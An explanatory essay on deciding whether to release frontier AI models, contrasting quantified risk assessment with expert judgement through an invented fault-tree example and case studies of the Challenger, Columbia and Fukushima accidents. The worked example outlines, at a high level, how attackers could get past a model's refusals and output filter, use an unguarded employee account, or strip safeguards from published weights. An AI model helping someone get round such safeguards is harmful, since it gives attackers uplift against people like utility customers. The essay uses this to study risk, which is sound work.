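# Quantified risk estimates and expert judgement in decisions to release AI systems

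## What a release decision is, and two ways of making it

A release decision is the choice to put an AI system into use, inside or outside the company that built it, or to delay, restrict or withhold it. The choice is hardest for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because the abilities that make such a model useful to a chemist or a network engineer can also help someone plan an attack. There are two broad ways to judge whether the danger is small enough. One is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts list the sequences of events that could end in harm, estimate the probability and consequence of each, and combine the estimates into a total. The other is expert judgement, in which people with relevant knowledge draw a conclusion from the evidence without following a fixed rule.

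The company that trained the model usually makes the decision. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, trace much of the danger to a small number of "go/no-go" decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy the finished model. Whoever decides to go ahead accepts some risk, even if nobody writes down how much. In their example, a company that deploys a system accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. The company policies in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include options other than a plain yes or no, such as releasing the model with extra safeguards, limiting access to authorised users, and halting development.

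How far a company can reverse a release depends on what it releases. If it keeps the model on its own servers and sells access, it can watch for abuse, cut off users, fix faults and withdraw the model, although withdrawal does not undo harm already done. If it publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, anyone can download and keep a copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call this "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. The developer can no longer see how people use the model, outsiders can train the safeguards away, and fixes reach only those who choose to install them. Most of the evidence for such a decision therefore has to exist before the release, when harm can only be predicted.

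### Risk as three questions

Engineers usually take their definition of risk from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each possible course of events then becomes a triplet, made up of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

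R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N.

Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "probability times consequence". Under it, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths equals one certain death, since both come to one expected death, yet few people would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to keep the list, or to plot it as a curve showing the chance of at least a given level of damage. When the probabilities are themselves uncertain, they draw a family of curves.

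Two further points in Kaplan and Garrick's paper matter for AI. Critics of the first large reactor risk study had complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding an "other" category, with its own probability, for everything the analysts had not thought of. They also treated probability as a measure of a state of knowledge. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident that it will happen as they are of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. On this view, a probability does not require a long run of past cases, and a carefully stated expert opinion is a probability too. This makes the contrast between calculation and judgement less sharp than it sounds.

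### A worked example

A PRA relies mainly on two diagrams, the event tree and the fault tree. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches at each later step according to whether a barrier holds or fails. A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome, the "top event", and works backward to the combinations of faults that could produce it. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published, combines faults mainly through two kinds of junction. An AND gate passes a fault upward only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate does so if at least one occurs.

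Suppose a company wants to sell access to a model that is good at writing attack code. All the facts and figures here are invented. The harm under study is a long outage at a water utility, and the initiating event is a criminal group setting out to use the model against one. Four things must then happen:

1. The group gets usable help from the model in spite of its safeguards.
2. It turns that help into a working intrusion.
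3. The utility's defences miss the intrusion.
4. Staff fail to restore service within a day.

The first step needs a fault tree because the safeguards can fail in more than one way. The model may answer a request it should refuse AND the filter that screens its answers may miss that answer, OR the group may get into an employee's account on which the safeguards are switched off.

| Input | Number | Origin |
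|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50 | EXPERT: a police analyst |
| Model fails to refuse | 0.2 | Test by hired attackers |
| Filter misses the answer | 0.1 | Test by hired attackers |
| Group obtains an employee's account | 0.01 | EXPERT: the company's head of security |
| Help leads to a working intrusion | 0.2 | EXPERT: a panel of hackers |
| Utility's defences miss it | 0.5 | Records of past intrusions |
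| No restoration within a day | 0.1 | EXPERT: a utility engineer |

The analyst multiplies 0.2 by 0.1 at the AND gate to get 0.02, then adds 0.01 at the OR gate to get 0.03, ignoring a negligible overlap. That figure goes into the first branch of the event tree, and the path to a long outage has probability 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0003 for each attempt. Fifty attempts a year give 0.015 long outages a year, or one in about 67 years. The neighbouring branch, where staff restore service in time, gives 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 50 = 0.135 short outages a year. A fifth expert supplies a cost for each kind of outage, and the result is a list of two triplets.

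Reactor analysts follow the same routine on a far larger scale. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, they work out the likelihood of each combination of failures, add up the likelihoods of the sequences that lead to the same outcome, and multiply the total by the frequency of the initiating event.

Experts supplied four of the seven numbers in the table, and the other three also depend on judgement. Somebody decided that hired attackers resemble criminals, and that past intrusions are a fair guide to ones planned with an AI model. The shape of the tree depends on judgement too. Multiplying the probabilities at the AND gate is correct only if the refusal and the filter fail independently. If the same wording trick defeats both, engineers call it a common-cause failure, meaning that one event disables several safeguards the analysis treated as separate. Vesely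 and colleagues tell the analyst to ask how likely the second fault is given the first. If that probability is 0.8 instead of 0.1, the estimate for the first step rises from 0.03 to about 0.17. The estimated frequency of long outages then becomes about once in 12 years, though no test result has changed.

Omissions from the analysis can matter even more. According to the handbook, a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst finds most credible. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, the calculated probability that both fail is one in a million. But if the analyst has ignored another route to failure with a probability of one in ten thousand, the system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than calculated. To Vesely and colleagues, a result such as 10⁻¹⁶ means only that the system will fail in some way nobody considered. Uncertainty about what an analysis omits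 is called completeness uncertainty. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" line includes these omissions in the sum, but their size remains unknown.

The tree is still useful for comparing options. If the company published the weights instead, a group able to run and retrain the model could remove the refusals and wouldn't have to get past a filter or use an employee's account. The probability of the first step would rise from 0.03 to nearly 1, and the estimate from 0.015 long outages a year to about 0.5. The tree also helps show that the total includes some outages that would have happened without the model. If another expert puts that share at a third, the closed release adds 0.010 long outages a year. This increase, the model's uplift to attackers, is the figure that matters for the decision.

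### Three questions that the debate runs together

People who argue for "numbers" or for "judgement" are often answering different questions. One question is who or what produces the estimate. In the example, the 0.015 came from a formula whose inputs were mostly human opinions. The company could instead have asked a panel for the final figure, perhaps through structured expert elicitation, which is a set procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them.

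Paté-Cornell (2025) contrasts quantitative analysis, which yields numerical results, with qualitative assessment, which generally yields adjectives such as "small". This distinction is separate from whether a formula or a person produces the answer, since an expert can say "one in fifty" and a scoring formula can return "high". Some assessments fall between the quantitative and the qualitative. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites Britain's National Risk Register, whose compilers score threats from pandemics to cyberattacks and sort them into bands of likelihood and impact.

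Koessler and colleagues separate limits that determine a decision from limits that merely inform it. Both verbal and numerical risk estimates can be used in either way. Meta's policy, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises it, rules out the release of a model in the "high" risk tier, so a verbal rating can block a release. A nuclear reactor regulator may have a calculated frequency of core damage and still treat it as one input among several. Engineers call this a risk-informed decision. Someone can therefore consistently want experts to provide numerical estimates without wanting those estimates to determine the decision.

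Rules that do bind come in several forms, and not all of them mention probability:

- A risk threshold is a limit on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. In US civil aviation, Koessler and colleagues note, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.
- A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers safeguards or a pause, whatever the estimated probability of harm. The water example might have one at the point where the model can break into a test network unaided.
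- A deterministic requirement is a design rule that engineers must meet whatever the calculated probability. "No single failure may defeat the safeguards" is a typical one.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk model can serve as part of that evidence, though Touzet and colleagues warn that writing a safety case is no substitute for working through the scenarios.

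These rules can give different results for the same system. The invented model might well pass a risk threshold of one long outage in 50 years, since the estimate is one in 67. It fails the single-failure rule because one stolen account gets past everything, and that rule applies even though the theft is unlikely. The NRC's *Risk Assessment in Regulation* describes a similar difference in reactor regulation. Under the traditional deterministic approach, regulators asked what could go wrong and with what consequences; under the risk-informed approach, they also asked how likely it was.

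### The case for each side

The best argument for numbers is that other people can examine and dispute them. A manager who sees 0.1 beside the filter can ask where it came from, try 0.8, and see how the result changes, but has nothing to dispute in the claim that "the safeguards are strong". Numbers also put different things on one scale, so a company can compare a closed release with an open one, or spend its safety budget on whichever of the cyber and biological risks is larger. Koessler and colleagues stress that a company that fixes a limit before it knows the result will find it harder to justify whatever risk the finished product turns out to carry. Kaplan and Garrick don't see thin data as an objection, because probability is meant for handling a lack of data. An incomplete list of scenarios is also not in itself a reason to prefer the alternative, since the list for the alternative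 is incomplete too.

The case for judgement is that people who work on a system may know things that the tree leaves out. A tester who has spent weeks with a model may have seen behaviour that fits no branch. An engineer may know that the filter was rushed, or that the hired attackers were not very good. Such knowledge can be decisive before anyone can express it as a probability, but a rule that considers only the calculated figure excludes it. People also tend to give numbers too much weight, particularly when they look precise, as Touzet and colleagues concede while arguing for their use. And if the figure alone decides the matter, a company that wants to release has a reason to produce a low one. Kaplan and Garrick wanted the analysis to be only one input to a decision that also weighs costs and benefits, and they held that no risk is acceptable in isolation. This doesn't settle what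 to do when the figure is below the limit but the people who know the system best want to stop.

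## Accident investigations: the Space Shuttle

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the Space Shuttle's solid-fuel booster rockets, advised against launching the next morning because the forecast was far colder than any conditions the boosters' rubber seals had flown in. NASA's managers believed that the chance of losing a Shuttle was about 1 in 100,000. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, NASA launched, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing its crew of seven. The same engineers had tolerated damage to the seals for years, and the NASA managers' figure had no calculation behind it, so the accident does not fully support either lesson that people draw from it, that NASA should have trusted the engineers or that it should have calculated the risk.

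### How NASA gave up calculating

NASA had tried PRA in the 1960s and disliked the results. According to Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, analysts put the chance of a successful Apollo mission at under 5%, and the agency's administrator, who feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm", ended the work. Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, takes this from a 1989 magazine article by Trudy Bell and Karl Esch, based on interviews. The details may have been exaggerated, since a NASA guide to PRA begins the story with "Legend has it". But Boyer (2018), in a NASA presentation, gives the same outline, saying that NASA did not consider quantitative risk assessment until after Challenger. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, mention exceptions for launches that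 required a probabilistic study.

The Apollo estimate fits poorly with the program's results. Six of the seven crews that set out to land on the Moon did so and came home, which would be almost impossible if each had less than a one-in-twenty chance. Jones thinks the frightening estimate made everyone so careful that the missions did better than predicted. The analysts may also have simply been too pessimistic, which is how senior people at NASA saw it. The head of Apollo reliability and safety decided that "statistics don't count for anything" and that careful design was what reduced risk.

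Engineers went through the Shuttle part by part and graded each possible failure by its worst effect. A part whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew was "Criticality 1", or "1R" if it had a backup. NASA policy forbade flying with such parts, so each one needed a written rationale and a waiver, according to reviewers for the National Academies. The grades showed how bad a failure would be but not how likely. NASA added words for likelihood in 1987, after the Challenger accident. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* objects that "very unlikely" seemed to mean about one in a million in one column and one in a hundred in another, so two engineers could rank equally dangerous failures differently.

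### Estimates from 1 in 25 to 1 in 100,000

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, collects risk estimates that people made before the launch or soon after it. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) contains another set.

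| Who made the estimate | What fails | Probability per flight |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | Whole Shuttle | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers | Whole Shuttle | About 1 in 100 |
| Range safety officer, from all past solid rockets | One rocket | 1 in 25 |
| Contractor's study for NASA | Solid boosters | About 1 in 40 |
| Air Force review of that study | Solid boosters | About 1 in 100 |
| Engineers at the main engines' manufacturer | Main engines | 1 in 10,000 |
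| NASA engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center | Main engines | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | Main engines | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Many of those rockets were new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. With great care, a manufacturer might get the rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. A Shuttle had two boosters, so its risk of a booster failure was double that of a single rocket. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one.

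NASA needed an estimate of the risk of booster failure because a Shuttle was due to carry a space probe with a plutonium power source. The contractor counted past rocket explosions and found a failure rate of about 1 in 40. The NASA office that had paid for the work set this aside and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, on the strength of "engineering judgment". The Air Force reviewers objected that the assumption had no quantitative basis. NASA's own internal analysis then used 1 in 100,000. Managers had expressed a strong opinion as a probability and preferred it to the record of explosions, so this was not a case of a PRA overruling the experts.

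The engineers also disagreed among themselves. Their risk estimates for the main engines differed by a factor of more than a hundred, and the lowest came from the people who built the engines and presumably knew them best.

Feynman made a separate estimate for the engines. They had run for about 250,000 seconds, on test stands and in flight, and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with 13 of the failures in the first half of that running time. Engineers had since fixed many of the causes. Feynman guessed that at least one more surprise would turn up in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine fires for about 500 seconds on a mission, so this comes to at least one surprise in 500 engine-flights, not counting known faults that NASA hadn't fixed. Feynman thus made a rough estimate for Kaplan and Garrick's "other" line, based on how often unknown faults had already appeared.

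### A safety factor of three

Each booster was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. According to the Presidential Commission, the rings were not designed to withstand hot gas, but on the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. Tests the next year persuaded managers at Marshall, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, that a joint bent open under pressure and could leave the second ring useless. In December 1982 they reclassified the joint from Criticality 1R, where the R stood for redundant, to Criticality 1, but the Shuttle continued to fly.

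Officials now treated the damage as a measure of their safety margin. After a flight in January 1985, they noted that erosion had reached only a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had not failed until it was cut a full radius deep, so they concluded that the joint had a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge. An engineer might build a bridge to carry three times its expected load to allow for overweight lorries and bad steel. If an ordinary lorry cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all. The erosion was evidence that engineers did not understand the joint, so they could not rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

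Analysts had a formula for O-ring erosion. It assumed that the loss of rubber rose with the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring, an exponent they got by fitting a line to scattered data. Some points lay at twice the fitted value. Feynman accepted the exercise but objected to believing its answer. The stated safety margin also varied. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Presidential Commission that it was a factor of about two and a half, since the worst erosion in that kind of joint was 0.053 inches and a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. A questioner pointed out that Mulloy's earlier reviews had compared a predicted worst case of 0.090 inches with a limit of 0.095 inches, which leaves a margin of about 5%.

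A deterministic requirement also gives little protection if the people bound by it can redefine failure. For the turbine blades in the main engines, NASA started from an aviation rule that a part may run for only half as long as two test samples have run without failing. After one engine's blades cracked by 1,375 seconds of full-power running, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, without halving it. Officials later argued that only a complete break, not a crack, counted as a failure.

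### The night before the launch

Before the Challenger accident, the coldest O-ring temperature at launch had been 53°F, on the January 1985 flight. After that flight, engineers found jet-black grease along a 110-degree arc between the two O-rings of one joint, which meant hot gas had blown past the first ring. Forecasters expected about 26°F for Challenger's launch on the morning of 28 January 1986.

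The main telephone conference, which began at 8:45 p.m., linked Thiokol in Utah with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. As participants told the Presidential Commission, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained the danger. Cold rubber is hard, so the first ring would move into place more slowly, like a brick pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. If it took too long, the joint would bend open before the second ring could seal. When somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify this, he had no data and could only say that the cold was "away from goodness". Someone else pointed out that gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the damage on the cold flight was much worse, and that Thiokol's engineers had been trying since October to measure how the rubber behaved.

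Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended that NASA not launch with the rings below 53°F. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new limit on joint temperature on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He said that with such a limit they might have to wait until April to launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it.

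Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided among themselves. At about 11 p.m. they told NASA that temperature was a concern, that the data were inconclusive, and that they recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke up. None of the participants told the two officials at the top of the launch chain about the argument.

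Lund later said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had changed. In earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to show that its boosters were ready. That night, its engineers were trying to show that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. Feynman suggested to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible, because most of the joints did hold in the cold the next morning. The engineers had the same few data points under either rule, but if NASA had asked for proof of safety, the gaps in the data would have prevented the launch.

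Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, made an argument that required no probability, because on his reading an existing rule forbade the launch. He told Mulloy that he understood the boosters to be qualified only between 40°F and 90°F, and that nobody should fly them outside that range. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because that much propellant would cool only a few degrees in several hours at 100 below zero.

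### What the flight records could have added

The managers had looked for a temperature effect in the flight records and found none. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley explained why in a 1989 paper in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, and Cherry, in *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students, reprints their introduction. The participants had looked at a plot of the seven flights with damaged O-rings. In the list that Simonoff (1999) gives, those flights took place at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which shows no obvious pattern. They had left out the flights without damage because they thought these held no information about temperature. The Presidential Commission put them back:

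| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the evidence for a temperature effect, because the temperature cutoff was taken from the same data, but anyone on the call could have drawn up the table.

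Going from a pattern to a probability takes more work. The National Academies reviewers showed the steps, as an illustration of the method, using only data from before the accident. They first fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for how the chance of a yes-or-no event changes with some other quantity. If p is the probability that the first ring in a joint erodes and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, then, at the test pressure NASA was using by then:

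ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t.

This gives about 0.33 for each joint at 53°F and 0.95 at 31°F, the predicted joint temperature for Challenger. The next two probabilities came from counts. Gas had blown past an eroded first ring in 7 of 24 cases, and in 2 of those 7 it had also eroded the second ring. Multiplying 0.95 by 7/24 and then by 2/7 gives about 0.08 for each joint. The last step is the chance that an eroded second ring then fails, which the reviewers could not get from counts because no second ring had ever failed.

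That last number, the probability that the second ring would fail if attacked, could come only from judgement. Thiokol had such a judgement from one of its engineers, who wrote in July 1985 that if the second ring in such a joint came under attack, the outcome would be a "jump ball", meaning a toss-up. Suppose the probability is 0.5 and a double failure destroys the vehicle. With six such joints, the chance of losing the Shuttle is about 22%. If the second ring fails only one time in ten, the chance is still about 5%.

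Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley carried out a fuller analysis of the same kind. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% for a launch at 31°F and about 2% for a launch at 60°F.

These estimates are shaky. The formula extrapolates to 31°F, 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record, and the reviewers' 90% interval for erosion of the first ring ran from 0.5 to 1.0. Both teams also knew which part had failed, so they could ignore the hundreds of other items on the critical list. An analyst in January 1986 would not have known this, although Thiokol's engineers had identified the right joint without hindsight. The regression would not have given Mulloy the proof he wanted, but it would have replaced the demand for proof with a comparison between a risk of about 13% in the morning and about 2% on a warmer day. Even someone who distrusted both figures could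 have seen that a short delay would make the launch much safer. The engineers also thought a delay would be safer, but without figures they could not tell the managers how much safer, which the managers needed to weigh against the schedule.

### How the engineers came to accept the damage

"Trust the engineers" is harder to apply to the nine years before the launch decision than to the night of 27 January itself. In 1977 Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall center, called leaving the joint unchanged "unacceptable", while Thiokol's engineers doubted that the test results indicated a problem. By 1985 the strongest warnings came from inside Thiokol. That August, programme managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every known case of damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

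Some of the people who opposed the launch had helped to keep the Shuttle flying. When Boisjoly argued against the launch, he opened with an old chart that included the rationale for continuing to fly in normal weather, which he called "my comfort basis". In December 1985, seven weeks before the accident, McDonald had written to NASA asking it to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. The request came from a memo by Brian Russell, a member of Thiokol's seal team. When the Presidential Commission asked Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, had come to believe that the company should ship no more motors until it had a solution, but he admitted that he had told the wrong people.

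The sociologist Diane Vaughan used this history to explain the accident. According to Jones's summary of her work, she began by expecting to find misconduct but discovered that the apparent violations followed NASA's procedures. A waiver, for example, was the result of a formal risk assessment. The Commission had blamed a flawed decision process and managers who kept safety problems from their superiors, and many people concluded that managers under pressure had broken the rules. In Vaughan's account, each time the rings came back damaged and the crew came back safe, engineers and managers together widened what they counted as acceptable, and the next review started from the wider limit. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and it did not require anyone to hide problems or act in bad faith. People who overrate their own knowledge, as many do in experiments on overconfidence, would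 have widened the limit more readily.

This account weakens the case for insiders' judgement, because the people who know a system best have also had the most time to get used to its faults. Boisjoly had learned to live with the erosion, and what alarmed him in January 1986 was a temperature 22 degrees below that of any previous flight.

The teleconference before the Challenger launch also does little to support the case for quantified risk estimates. According to Jones, NASA's launch process required quantitative data before anyone could stop a launch, and it had no way of following up the concerns of a respected engineer who lacked them. Such a rule screens out early warnings, which nearly always come before the data. Jones still holds that abandoning probabilistic risk assessment was the fundamental mistake, but places the damage in the 1970s, when designers put the crew beside the rockets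 instead of above them and left out an escape system without working out how this affected the risk. Those design decisions are a more persuasive case for calculation than the teleconference, because a designer has years to gather data and can still change the vehicle.

### Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing, making a hole in the heat protection on its leading edge. The Shuttle broke up on re-entry. Jones recounts that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, to whose report Vaughan contributed, found the same pattern as before. Foam had hit the orbiter on earlier flights, the crews had returned safely, and NASA had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance matter.

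This time the engineers did have a calculation, a damage estimate they made with a model called Crater while Columbia was in orbit. The model was fitted to impacts by far smaller pieces of debris. Like an O-ring estimate at 31°F, the Crater estimate extrapolated beyond the data, but much further. Some engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers refused. A photograph might have settled the question better than either the model or the opinions about it.

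NASA also had a relevant PRA. More than a decade earlier, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck had studied the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles and ranked areas of its surface by how much the tiles there contributed to the risk of losing the vehicle. The ranking was useful for deciding where to inspect and repair first, whether or not the total risk estimate was accurate. But the foam hit a carbon panel on the edge of the wing rather than a tile. An analyst who treated the tile study as a study of the whole heat shield would have missed this risk, which is an example of completeness uncertainty.

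After the Columbia accident, NASA began inspecting the heat shield in orbit and prepared to repair it or rescue a crew. *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, a NASA presentation, describes how programme managers also came to use PRA as one input to decisions about flights.

### The early flights, recalculated

Near the end of the programme, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the then-current PRA to estimate the risk at earlier milestones, given the vehicle's design at each. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights. It then fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents had revealed what NASA needed to fix, and by the end it was almost ten times lower. A collectSPACE news story puts the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the flight on which Challenger was lost.

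If that is right, the engineers who said 1 in 100 were too optimistic by a factor of about ten, and the managers by a factor of about ten thousand. The flight record can't confirm it. A run of 24 safe flights followed by a loss has a probability of about 0.8% whether the risk on each flight is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, because the higher risk makes the loss about ten times more likely and the 24 successes about ten times less likely. At 1 in 100,000 the same run is about 800 times less likely. So the accident was very strong evidence against the managers' figure, but it doesn't help to choose between the engineers' figure and the later one. That choice depends entirely on the PRA, and nobody could have built Hamlin's model in 1985, because it included thirty years of knowledge and both fatal failures.

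### The launches nobody investigated

*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports the Commission's conclusion that managers had failed to prevent a predictable accident. But the odds that the joints would hold that morning may have been nearly seven to one in favour, based on the figure from Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. If the joints had held, the decision would have been just as bad, but few people would ever have heard of the teleconference. Those who had might have cited it as an example of NASA being right to press a nervous contractor.

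For the same reason, Challenger can't show how reliable engineers' warnings are in general. That would require a count of every time engineers at NASA or its contractors advised a delay, including the times managers went ahead and nothing happened. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that his level of management dealt with many problems that never reached the officials above. Readers of accident reports see only the launches that ended in disaster, so they can easily repeat the error of the managers who plotted only the damaged flights. According to Jones, the reports of both investigations suffered from hindsight. They made the causes look obvious and underplayed the fact that a vehicle with a 1-in-100 chance of failure will sooner or later fail somewhere.

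Feynman partly corrected for this by examining two systems that had not failed. He found no slackening of standards in the software for the Shuttle's computers. A separate group tested every change as a suspicious customer would, and programmers took any error it found seriously. Although all three main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, he found that standards for them had declined much as they had for the boosters, with cracked blades instead of eroded rings.

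## Accident investigations: Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX

Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers relied on a risk figure of 1 in 100,000 that nobody had calculated. Analysts did calculate the risks for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, and one of their results came close to what later happened, but the calculations did not prevent the accidents. A calculation can fail to prevent an accident for at least four reasons: it can leave out the scenario that occurs, rely on a wrong input, describe a system that has since changed, or produce a warning that nobody acts on. All four faults appear in these two cases, and they need different remedies.

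### The height of the wave

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the outside power supply to Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran on Japan's Pacific coast. The three reactors in operation shut down automatically and the emergency generators started. About fifty minutes later a tsunami flooded the site to a height of around 14 metres. All three reactor cores melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

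The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) reports that the designers planned for a wave of 3.1 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached in 1960 at Onahama, a port 50 kilometres to the south. The site naturally stood 30 to 35 metres above the sea. TEPCO cut it down to 10 metres for the first four reactors, mainly to save on pumping cooling water, and put the seawater pumps at 4 metres. The earthquake records behind the design went back only about 400 years. If a huge wave strikes once in 1,000 years on average, a 400-year record has a two-in-three chance of containing none.

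TEPCO revised its estimate several times, as a technical volume by the IAEA describes:

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 1960 tsunami at Onahama | 3.1 m | Built the plant |
| 2002 | Standard engineering method | 5.7 m | Raised pumps |
| 2008 | Government earthquake assessment | Up to 15.7 m | Asked for more study |
| 2008–09 | Model of an earthquake in the year 869 | Up to 9.2 m | Proposed more surveys |
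| 2009 | Standard method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | Raised pump motors |

The gap between 6.1 and 15.7 metres comes mostly from an assumption about where earthquakes could start. The standard method, from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, prescribed the possible locations. TEPCO ran 145 simulations with it in 2002, but none included an earthquake in the stretch of the Japan Trench opposite the plant, because there was no record of one there. The government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that same year that a magnitude 8 tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. When analysts simulated one opposite the plant, the water reached about 9 metres in front of the first four reactors and 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, well above the ground there.

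*TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) uses court testimony that the early inquiries did not have to reconstruct what happened next. The engineers who had ordered the calculation began to study a breakwater and a seawall. One of their superiors, Kazuhiko Yamashita, later told prosecutors that he had thought it unrealistic to build for such a wave. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the second-in-command of the nuclear division, decided that TEPCO would ask the civil engineers' society to study the matter and would keep the old design height in the meantime. Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami group, testified that he "lost heart". Toshimichi Kaneto, who worked under Takao, expected the society to confirm the danger because he knew of no technical argument against the government's assessment. In 2009 the group proposed a company-wide team to plan defences, but TEPCO rejected the proposal. The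 society was still studying the matter when the tsunami struck.

Muto's decision had some justification. According to the IAEA's account of TEPCO's reasons, other utilities used the same standard method, the government's disaster council did not take an earthquake off Fukushima into account, and Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake was credible in the trench. The 15.7-metre estimate was also close to the real height partly by luck. It assumed an earthquake of a little over magnitude 8. The real one broke such a long stretch of fault that several sets of waves reached the plant almost together and reinforced one another, which nobody had foreseen.

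Japan's courts have disagreed about how much weight the estimate deserved. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), a district court found the government's assessment scientifically reliable and held that a nuclear operator must prevent an accident even if the possibility is remote. It ordered four former executives to pay about 13 trillion yen. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* reports that the Tokyo High Court later overturned the order because it did not consider the tsunami foreseeable. Japan's top court finalized the acquittal of two executives in the separate criminal case, according to Arab News (2025).

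But in 2008, while it waited for the society, TEPCO could have protected the emergency generators from flooding without building a seawall. Even if the estimate was too uncertain to justify a seawall, it might have justified watertight doors. The operator of Tokai Daini, another plant on the same coast, decided to put a 7-metre wall around its emergency pumps after a much smaller upward revision.

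### What the plant's risk analysis left out

TEPCO also had PRAs of its reactors, but these gave no warning. According to the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix to their 2014 study of the accident, the company's analysts put the frequency of core damage at about one in a million per reactor per year. They counted only internal events, meaning faults that begin inside the plant, and left out earthquakes and tsunamis. They also analysed each reactor on its own and assumed that if it lost power, a neighbouring reactor could supply it.

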